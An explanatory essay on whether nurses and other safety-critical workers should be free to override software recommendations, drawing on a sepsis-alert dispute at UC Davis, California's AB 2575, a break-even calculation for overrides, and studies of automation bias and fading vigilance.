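# The right of workers to override algorithmic recommendations in safety-critical jobs

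## What a right to override is and why dangerous work raises the question

A right to override is a worker's entitlement to decide against what software recommends. It matters most in jobs where a mistake can kill someone. Nurses, pilots, plant operators and others in these jobs increasingly act on software recommendations. Lawmakers, employers and unions disagree about how free these workers should be to reject the recommendations, and about who should be responsible for the harm when a worker wrongly rejects or follows one. Much of the current argument concerns hospitals, and one hospital case involves most of the issues in dispute.

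### One sepsis alert

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert had marked one of her patients as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection and a major cause of death in American hospitals. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules, as she described them, required nurses to follow a protocol once a patient was flagged. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the newspaper's report in Becker's Hospital Review.

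UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends steps such as the blood draw but does not require them. It said that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that it disciplines nurses over an override only when the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". Both sides have a stake in the issue, and Beebe is also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that campaigns on it. Both accounts could be true, since a hospital can call a step optional in its written rules while ward staff treat it as compulsory.

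The negative test does not mean that Beebe's judgment would be a safe rule for the next patient, either. People with blood cancers get sepsis often, and *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients*, a study of the scores that doctors use to detect sepsis, notes that patients with weakened immune systems frequently lack usual signs such as fever or pus. Leukaemia could therefore mislead a confident nurse as well as the software. A needless blood draw also does much less harm than a missed case of sepsis, which is presumably why a hospital would attach a standard response to the alert.

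Beebe's alert was a recommendation, which here means any score, alert, ranking, classification or proposed action that software gives a worker. An override is a worker's decision to go against a recommendation. The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Senate, defines it almost the same way. If Beebe had declined to draw the blood, she would have overridden the alert. If the patient had then turned out to be septic, her decision would have been a false override, meaning an override of a correct recommendation.

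Software of this kind is a clinical decision support system, meaning that its output informs decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or timing of care. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) identifies the UC Davis tool as the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, a health-records software company, is the developer, the party that makes the system. UC Davis was the deployer, the party that puts it to use, which is usually the employer. The model classified the patient, and the hospital's protocol called for a blood draw based on that classification. A nurse who wants to override is therefore usually in a dispute with her employer and its rules.

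No machine handled the needle, so Beebe was a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, a system's output before it takes effect. She could follow the alert on her own, but by her account she needed a doctor's involvement to depart from it.

A rubber stamp is a reviewer who approves outputs without a check that could have led to a different decision. Beebe had formed her own view and acted against it, so laziness was not the problem. If she read the rules correctly, she was a rubber stamp against her will, because no check of hers could have changed what happened. But if UC Davis described the rules correctly, she was free to decide and wrongly believed she was not. A more familiar cause of rubber-stamping is too much trust in the algorithm. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm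 over their own observations. Researchers call it automation bias when a person follows an automated recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it.

The remaining term is the liability shield, an arrangement in which the presence of a human reviewer reduces the developer's or deployer's liability. UC Davis's stated position was that "ultimate decision-making authority resides with the human physicians and nurses". Beebe described no injury, but if the blood draw had given the patient an infection, a lawyer for the hospital or for Epic could have used that statement of nurses' authority to argue that the draw was Beebe's own decision and the infection her fault.

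### Four things the right can mean

People who call for a right to override may be asking for permission to decide differently from the algorithm. They may want the time, information and working control needed to do so. They may want protection from the employer's penalties, or from blame when harm follows. Small changes to Beebe's case show how a worker can have any one of these without the others.

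By UC Davis's account, Beebe had permission to override the alert, but she had little information on which to base that decision. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the Journal. Another sepsis system, TREWS, lists reasons beside its warning, which a doctor or nurse can check against the patient, according to Scientific American. Time matters as much as information. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Senator Ed Markey spoke of nurses who cannot override software without permission from "a supervisor who is three floors away", MeriTalk reported. A nurse with five other patients may reasonably conclude that drawing the blood is quicker than getting permission.

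A worker can also have the means to override a recommendation without having permission. The blood would not be drawn unless Beebe drew it, so she could have refused. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, did refuse. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he recounts how an alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to give it anyway.

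Hart's override seems to have held because a doctor, who had more authority, happened to overhear the argument and stepped in. Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine to raise the blood pressure without adding fluid, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital declined to comment.

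Protection from retaliation is also a separate matter. Retaliation means dismissal, discipline, worse shifts or any other penalty for using a right. If UC Davis had promised Beebe never to retaliate over an override and had changed nothing else, her job would have been safe. But a supervisor could still have sent a colleague to draw the blood, the alert would still have come without reasons, and the patient's family could still have sued her if he had died of untreated sepsis.

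A law could instead make the hospital and Epic, rather than the nurse, liable for any harm the alert led to. Such a law would have protected Beebe, who drew blood under protest, from a claim over an infected needle site, but she would still have had to draw the blood.

California Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote AB 2575, a bill on overrides. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed it in September 2026. Ortega told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that health workers are in a "double bind": they take the blame if they follow a machine that is wrong, and they risk retaliation if they override it. This makes blame hard to legislate about, because a ban on retaliation for overriding helps only workers who override, while those who follow the machine need a rule on whether the hospital or the developer may argue that their obedience caused the harm.

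Surveys by National Nurses United, the national union with which Beebe's is affiliated, suggest that nurses seldom think they have even permission to override an algorithm. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of that group, about 250 people, 17 percent said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31 percent said they were not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union's *Risky Business* describes a later survey of 2,300 members, in which 29 percent said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its determinations. Healthcare Brew reports that the 29 percent applied to data on wounds and pain, and that the figure for predictions about patient outcomes was 40 percent.

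These figures come from a union and record what nurses believe about the rules, which was the point in dispute at UC Davis. But a nurse's belief probably predicts what she will do at a bedside better than the policy manual does. The questions also cover only permission, so some of the 17 percent who said they were allowed to override may have had no time to do it, or good reason to fear the consequences.

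### Why dangerous work is different

Workers in every trade reject software's suggestions, usually without objection. A copy editor doesn't need a legal right to ignore a spelling checker. In safety-critical work, however, a mistake can cause severe and often irreversible harm. Fluid in a patient's lungs, for example, can kill her before anyone has settled who was right, so the usual remedy for a bad instruction at work, complying now and complaining later, does not protect her.

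Workers in dangerous jobs may also have little time to act. *Nurse case study Float nurses failure to follow sepsis protocol guidelines*, from NSO, which insures nurses, describes a patient who received antibiotics seven hours after arriving in the emergency department. The plaintiff's expert put the limit at three hours. The nurse had tried to advocate for the patient, at times unprofessionally, but critical steps of the sepsis protocol were late, partly because she did not know the procedures for a computer outage. She faced both a legal claim and disciplinary action over her conduct. The case shows the time limits and the legal and disciplinary risks a nurse has to consider before setting a sepsis protocol aside, although the dispute was not about a nurse rejecting an algorithm.

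The duty is also personal. Nurses and pilots usually hold a licence, and an employer's instruction does not always excuse them. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that patient advocacy is part of a nurse's scope of practice, so a nurse must alert the doctors or the hospital to anything she believes would not benefit the patient. An employer who tells such a worker to follow the software may be telling her to neglect an obligation she cannot give up.

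The physical risk in a nurse's decision to follow or override an algorithm falls on the patient, whereas a pilot shares the danger with the passengers. If the nurse complies to protect her job, the patient gets the needle, and if she overrides and is wrong, the patient's sepsis goes untreated. The worker's interest can therefore conflict with the patient's, and the patient usually doesn't know that a choice is being made.

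These points do not establish that workers should have the final say. Severe harm and short time are also why hospitals write protocols, because a tired nurse with several patients can miss a pattern that a computer would catch. A licence certifies general competence, but its holder can still be wrong about a particular patient.

### What unions and hospitals fear

The unions fear that workers will have to obey bad software and then take the blame for it. California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet supporting Ortega's bill, argues that discipline, performance penalties and extra workload can push nurses to follow outputs that conflict with their own assessment of a patient. The union expects that when harm results, developers and employers will escape liability by "shifting responsibility on to a human health care worker in the loop". Sandy Reding, the union's president,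 called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*.

Obeying an alert takes up staff time even when the flagged patient comes to no harm. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, told Scientific American that he estimates roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that hospital policy makes bedside staff evaluate every one. These checks take them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools and leaves decisions to care teams.

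A hospital may drop a tool that nurses doubt even if they have no legal right to override it. UC Davis tried the BioButton, a chest sensor, for about a year before dropping it. Beebe found its alerts vague. She says nurses were catching deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device, while the hospital says the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors. The two explanations are similar. But a nurse who doubts an alert about a current patient cannot wait a year for the hospital to drop the tool.

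The California Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, maintains in its talking points for members, *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), that clinicians already have full authority over care and full accountability for it. It fears that if a clinician "wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert", the hospital could take no corrective action because the law would treat correction as retaliation. In a letter to the state senate, *AB 2575 (Ortega) — Oppose* (2026), the association objects to "unrestrained authority to override" without review or supervision. The California Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, also opposed the bill. Beebe experienced the approval as an obstacle, but to a physician it can look like ordinary supervision.

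Hospitals also worry about the tools themselves. California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an earlier letter that medical-technology and life-science groups also signed, predicts that hospitals would pull back or delay software that already helps patients, such as sepsis alerts. It also objects to the paperwork, since a decades-old program that checks for drug interactions would need the same disclosures as a new diagnostic model. Technology companies raised a similar objection to a related California bill, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). They thought its definition of AI was broad enough to cover tools already regulated and widely used. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director defended the alerts on the grounds that sepsis looks different in different patients and a clinician with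 several of them may not see the pattern developing.

The hospitals' prediction about withdrawn tools and the unions' prediction about scapegoats both come from interested parties. The hospitals' complaint about corrective action is harder to dismiss. Ortega answered that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care, and she planned amendments clarifying that employers could discipline workers for other reasons. But an employer who reviews a harmful override has to judge whether the nurse was careless or unlucky, and a nurse who expects that review may stop overriding. How much to worry about either outcome depends on how often workers are right when they override.

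## When overriding an algorithm makes the outcome safer

A worker who can override an algorithm will correct some of its mistakes and reject some of its correct recommendations. Overriding makes the work safer only if the corrections prevent more harm than the mistaken rejections cause, and the point at which this happens can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even point

Let e be the software's error rate, meaning the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let d be the share of those errors that the worker catches, and let f be the share of the software's correct recommendations that the worker wrongly overrides. A wrong decision can then come about in two ways. Either the software errs and the worker misses it, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases, or the software is right and the worker overrides it anyway, which happens in (1 − e)f. The joint error rate of worker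 and software is the sum:

joint error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

A worker who followed every recommendation would have an error rate of e. Overriding helps only if the joint error is lower than that, which means that ed must be larger than (1 − e)f, or:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them are wrong. The worker catches 60 percent of the 50 errors, so 20 get through. If she also overrides 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 19 mistakes, and the combined error rate is 3.9 percent, lower than the software's 5 percent. If she overrides 5 percent of the correct ones, she adds 47.5 mistakes and the combined rate rises to 6.75 percent. Patients would then be better off if she followed the software every time.

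When the algorithm's error rate e is 5 percent, (1 − e)/e is 19, so overriding makes the outcome safer only if the worker is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At an error rate of 1 percent, the worker must be more than 99 times as likely. A worker who catches 60 percent of the errors must therefore override less than about 3 percent of the correct recommendations at the 5 percent error rate, and less than about 0.6 percent at the 1 percent rate.

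In other words, overriding reduces mistakes when more than half of a worker's overrides are right, because ed represents the correct overrides and (1 − e)f represents the false ones.

This assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. That holds when there are only two choices, such as whether to draw blood, but a doctor who rejects one wrong drug may pick another. The formula also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in dangerous work.

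### When one mistake is worse than the other

Let H be the harm from following a wrong recommendation and h the harm from a false override. The condition becomes:

d/f > ((1 − e)/e) × (h/H)

When software recommends restarting a unit in a chemical plant, an operator who refuses loses some production if the software is right but may prevent an explosion if it is wrong. If the harm from following a wrong recommendation (H) is ten times the harm from overriding a correct one (h), the required ratio at a 5 percent error rate falls from 19 to 1.9. The worker in the second example above, who raised the number of mistakes from 50 to 67.5 per thousand, would then cut total harm by about half.

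With sepsis alerts, by contrast, a wrong override is the worse error. Following a false alert leads to a needless blood draw, while overriding a true one may kill the patient. If the wrong override is ten times as bad and 5 percent of alerts are false, a nurse would have to override false alerts at 190 times the rate of true ones to make the outcome safer, which few nurses could do. But alerts are often wrong far more than 5 percent of the time. Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse in Modesto, estimated that roughly half of the alerts he receives are false. At that rate the required ratio falls to 10, so a nurse who overrides 60 percent of the false alerts would have to override fewer than 6 percent of the true ones.

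Hospitals therefore have most reason to fear a clinician overriding an accurate safety alert when the alert calls for a precaution that takes little effort. Such overrides can be catastrophic in other fields too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the opposite one from its collision-avoidance system. These numbers make a right to refuse a risky action easier to defend than a right to skip a check.

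### Workers who caught faulty scores

Researchers can seldom measure d and f in real work, because nobody wants to give wrong recommendations to people making decisions about children or patients. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally gave some wrong risk scores to child-welfare hotline workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had entered zeros where the records held other values.

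De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared the displayed and corrected scores with the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that the fault had marked wrongly. They did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

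The workers could do this because they had information that the faulty score lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the original records. They had also learned to judge cases before the software was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired afterward would do as well.

These results show that workers could tell good scores from bad ones, but not that their overrides passed the break-even point. Workers closed 43 percent of the wrongly marked cases and about a third of the marked cases overall, which gives a d/f of roughly 1.3. If every departure from a correct mark were a false override, the workers would have done better to obey unless more than 40 percent of the marks were wrong. Many of those departures were probably reasonable, though, since the score measures only one of the things a worker has to consider.

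The fault also did not occur at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression to adjust for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They found that workers had a slight tendency to follow a mandatory mark shown in error, but still concluded that workers corrected for the faulty scores more often than not.

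A randomized trial in another county gives better evidence on what happens to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases handled by teams of social workers. The teams could consult a risk score for a random selection of families and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past and focused on what had changed. They had not simply investigated more of the high-scoring children.

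Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, without using the workers' judgment. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the children did no better than under the workers' decisions, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. This part of the result is a simulation, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm alone decided. The county had also deliberately kept details of the current allegation out of the software, so the workers always had information that it lacked.

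Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score kept their discretion, and the children in their cases had fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials are good evidence for giving workers a score, but weaker evidence on whether they should be able to reject it, because supervisors in the comparison group had no score to reject.

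### When the software does better alone

The broadest evidence against overriding comes from experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation.

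On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment in the collection, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at two different tasks. For overriding it to improve accuracy, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task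 are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

That result is encouraging for an experienced nurse but discouraging for one whose software now performs better than she does. It has limits, since many participants were students or online workers and the tasks may not resemble work on a hospital ward. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or confidence, so a right to see reasons may improve d less than its supporters hope.

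More recent studies with doctors have mostly found the same. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

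The published counts are enough to fill in the formula. The assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so e was 12.5 percent and the required ratio was 7. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, which makes d about 34 percent. They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the assistant was right, which makes f about 10 percent. The ratio of d to f was therefore a little over 3. The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with the assistant, but they would have made 92 if they had accepted all its answers.

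*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in longer answers. The study gave 101 American physicians written cases, based on real requests for a specialist's advice, and asked for a plan of care. Physicians who could consult an AI model, GPT-5.4, wrote better plans than those who could not, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model, so they evidently knew things that it had missed.

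The same researchers tested many AI systems without a physician and found potentially severe errors in between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The required ratio is about 33 for the best system and about 3 for the worst, so the same physician's overrides could be harmful with one product and valuable with another. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. A right to reject recommendations helps little with these errors, because when the software omits a test, the physician has no recommendation to reject.

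*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with even less room for correction, because the AI alone was right 97.7 percent of the time, for a required ratio of about 42. Doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.31 times as high with the AI as without it, and they abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in only 0.6 percent of readings.

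In most of these studies, clinicians had a disadvantage that they wouldn't have at work. A dermatologist answering written questions sees the same text as the software and cannot examine the patient, ask about a new medicine or look at the rash again a day later. The experiments fairly compare how well clinicians and software read a case, but they are a poor test of what a nurse adds at the bedside.

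Bail decisions do not have this weakness, because judges make them about real defendants and often know things that the algorithm doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on pretrial release. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose no better than chance. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a 2024 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that misconduct by released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the judges had released the same number of people on the algorithm's advice.

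The judges who did worse were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people in the following days. The 10 percent who beat the algorithm paid more attention to facts it did not consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. A judge's work differs from a nurse's, and bail decisions involve predicting future behaviour. But most of the judges did not beat the algorithm, even though they had the authority and extra information that unions ask for.

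### Why better software makes an override a worse bet

The case against a broad right gets stronger as software improves. If the software's error rate is 5 percent, the worker who catches 60 percent of errors and overrides 2 percent of correct recommendations makes 300 correct overrides and 190 false ones in 10,000 recommendations, so 61 percent of her overrides are right. If the developer cuts the error rate to 1 percent and she works as before, she makes 60 correct overrides and 198 false ones, so only 23 percent are right. The total number of mistakes is then 238, compared with the 100 that the software would have made alone.

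The worker is as good at her job as before, but she now has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. A law that protects all her overrides would then mostly protect mistakes. A study in dermatology suggests how fast this can happen. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians an assistant that ran on Llama 4 Scout, a freely available model. When they ran it on GPT-5 instead, it answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly, which would raise the required ratio from 7 to 13.

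Workers may adapt to good software by overriding it less often, which would lower f. But they may also stop checking its recommendations, which would lower d. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better, and he concluded that the best joint results may require a weaker AI. An employer who buys more accurate software therefore can't assume that workers will keep catching errors at the same rate.

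Defenders of the right can reply that e is an average, and that the software may be wrong much more often for some patients. Suppose the software with the 1 percent error rate is wrong 20 percent of the time for patients with an unusual condition, who make up 200 of the 10,000 cases. The required ratio for those patients is 4, well below the same worker's ratio of 30. If she overrides the software only in that group, the number of mistakes falls from 100 to about 79. The right is worth having in this example, but only if she knows which patients belong to the group and follows the software for everyone else.

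There is good evidence that people do better than software on some groups of cases. *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* compared software alone with clinicians who used it to assess macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The software did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on overall severity, but 18 of the 24 clinicians did better than the software on the late stage of the disease. A hospital that looked only at overall severity would have left the decision to the software, even though most of the clinicians were better at recognising the most advanced cases.

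Software can also fail at one site after passing its tests elsewhere. The fault in Allegheny County came from the county's live data, and no accuracy figure from the historical records would have revealed it. Workers who could not override the score would have passed its mistakes on to families.

Sometimes a visible sign, such as a lack of supporting sources, marks the doubtful cases. The dermatology assistant was right 92.9 percent of the time when physicians judged that at least one of its sources supported the answer, and 65.8 percent of the time when they judged that none did. Physicians were worse at resisting wrong answers that seemed to have support. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer.

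The rarity of a case is not enough reason to trust the worker over the algorithm. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that unaided doctors were least accurate on rare diseases, and that AI helped them most with those cases. Both doctors and software can get an unusual case wrong, and a confident doctor who has seen two such patients may be less accurate than software trained on hundreds.

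Overrides can widen gaps between groups as well as narrow them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail reform in Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and income gaps were smaller under the workers' decisions than they would have been under the score alone.

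In the successful overrides, the worker knew a relevant fact that the software lacked. Hotline workers had heard the call, and Adam Hart had seen the dialysis catheter below his patient's collarbone. Melissa Beebe could also name such a fact, her patient's leukaemia, but it is less clear whether this made the alert more likely to be wrong. An employer could ask workers to state the fact when they override, which would probably deter some mistaken overrides. But that takes time, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed.

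## How human reviewers come to approve without checking

A worker can correct an algorithm's mistakes only if she looks for them, and people who review software's output all day often stop looking. Psychologists described the problem decades before hospitals had sepsis alerts. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She thought this made the person's job harder, because an operator who used to run the plant all day now gets little practice and has to act in the situations the designers did not foresee.

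Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt it without independently verifying it. They explained both by how people divide limited attention. This explanation fits a nurse who barely checks an alert because three other patients need her, and telling her to be more careful will not increase the attention she has available.

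### Automation bias

A reviewer with automation bias has the evidence against a recommendation in front of her, but she overlooks it or explains it away.

Medical researchers often cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as evidence of this. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' experience. The last column below shows each group's accuracy over the 40 images, estimated from those results.

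| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The inexperienced readers gave a different rating from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, but they reached the right rating on only about a fifth of the wrong ones, so they did little to separate good advice from bad. The researchers chose the 30 percent error rate, and a real product might be wrong much less often.

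Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once with an AI's marks and once without. Of the scans with false alarms from the AI, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable without the marks but only 23 percent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 of these judgments in each condition, which is too few to show that experts are immune.

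Training in AI does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group.

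Even the physicians who received errors got sound recommendations in half of their cases, so the damage on the three faulty cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have been better off without recommendations. But many of them followed the software even though they were free to ignore it and had learned that it makes mistakes.

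Doctors seldom defer to AI completely. In the 2026 dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was right kept it 65 percent of the time when the AI then gave a wrong one. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64 percent of the time. Chanda and colleagues point out that under pure automation bias, physicians would almost never resist bad advice. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have helped them resist it, whereas a nurse who receives a sepsis alert may not yet have formed a view of the patient.

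Software can also make reviewers more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The study suggests this may be "passive reassurance". A hospital that asked residents how sure they were would learn little about whether they had re-examined the image.

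Language models could worsen the bias because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this makes their advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion* considers the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Fading vigilance

When software is nearly always right, most of a reviewer's checks find nothing wrong. The checks begin to seem unnecessary, so she looks less closely and misses the occasional error. If the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a nurse reviews 40 in a shift, she will get a wrong one about once every two and a half shifts.

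Bainbridge drew on earlier research on vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Even in short tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

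Most experiments on AI advice would not detect this effect, because they contain far too many errors. In the mammogram study, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, and half were wrong for the physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, whereas fewer than one in 100 do in ordinary screening. Researchers raise these rates because, at one error in 100 cases, a reader would have to review 1,000 cases to see ten errors. But if people pay less attention when errors are rare, workers using good software will catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants in these experiments did.

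The best evidence against that worry comes from the lung pathology trial, where errors were much rarer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the software was wrong in 120 readings. The developers, who ran the trial, counted only 12 in which a doctor was harmfully misled into adopting the error. That is 0.2 percent of all readings, but 10 percent of those in which the software was wrong. The doctors also knew that someone would mark their answers, which pathologists do not expect in routine work.

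### The time budget

A reviewer who is short of time sees only the alert and perhaps the top of the patient's chart, then accepts or closes the alert. She misses whatever she would have found by reading further or going to the bedside.

Suppose a nurse receives 40 alerts in a 12-hour shift, and it takes her six minutes to check one properly by opening the chart, looking at the patient and recording her decision. Checking every alert would take four hours, a third of her shift, and she would have about 12 minutes between checks, on average, for all her other work. If that work leaves her only one hour for alerts, she can check 10 of the 40 properly or spend 90 seconds on each.

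If she catches 60 percent of the errors among the alerts she checks and none among the others, she catches 15 percent overall. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, she would stop 7 or 8 of them, while a nurse with time to check everything would stop 30.

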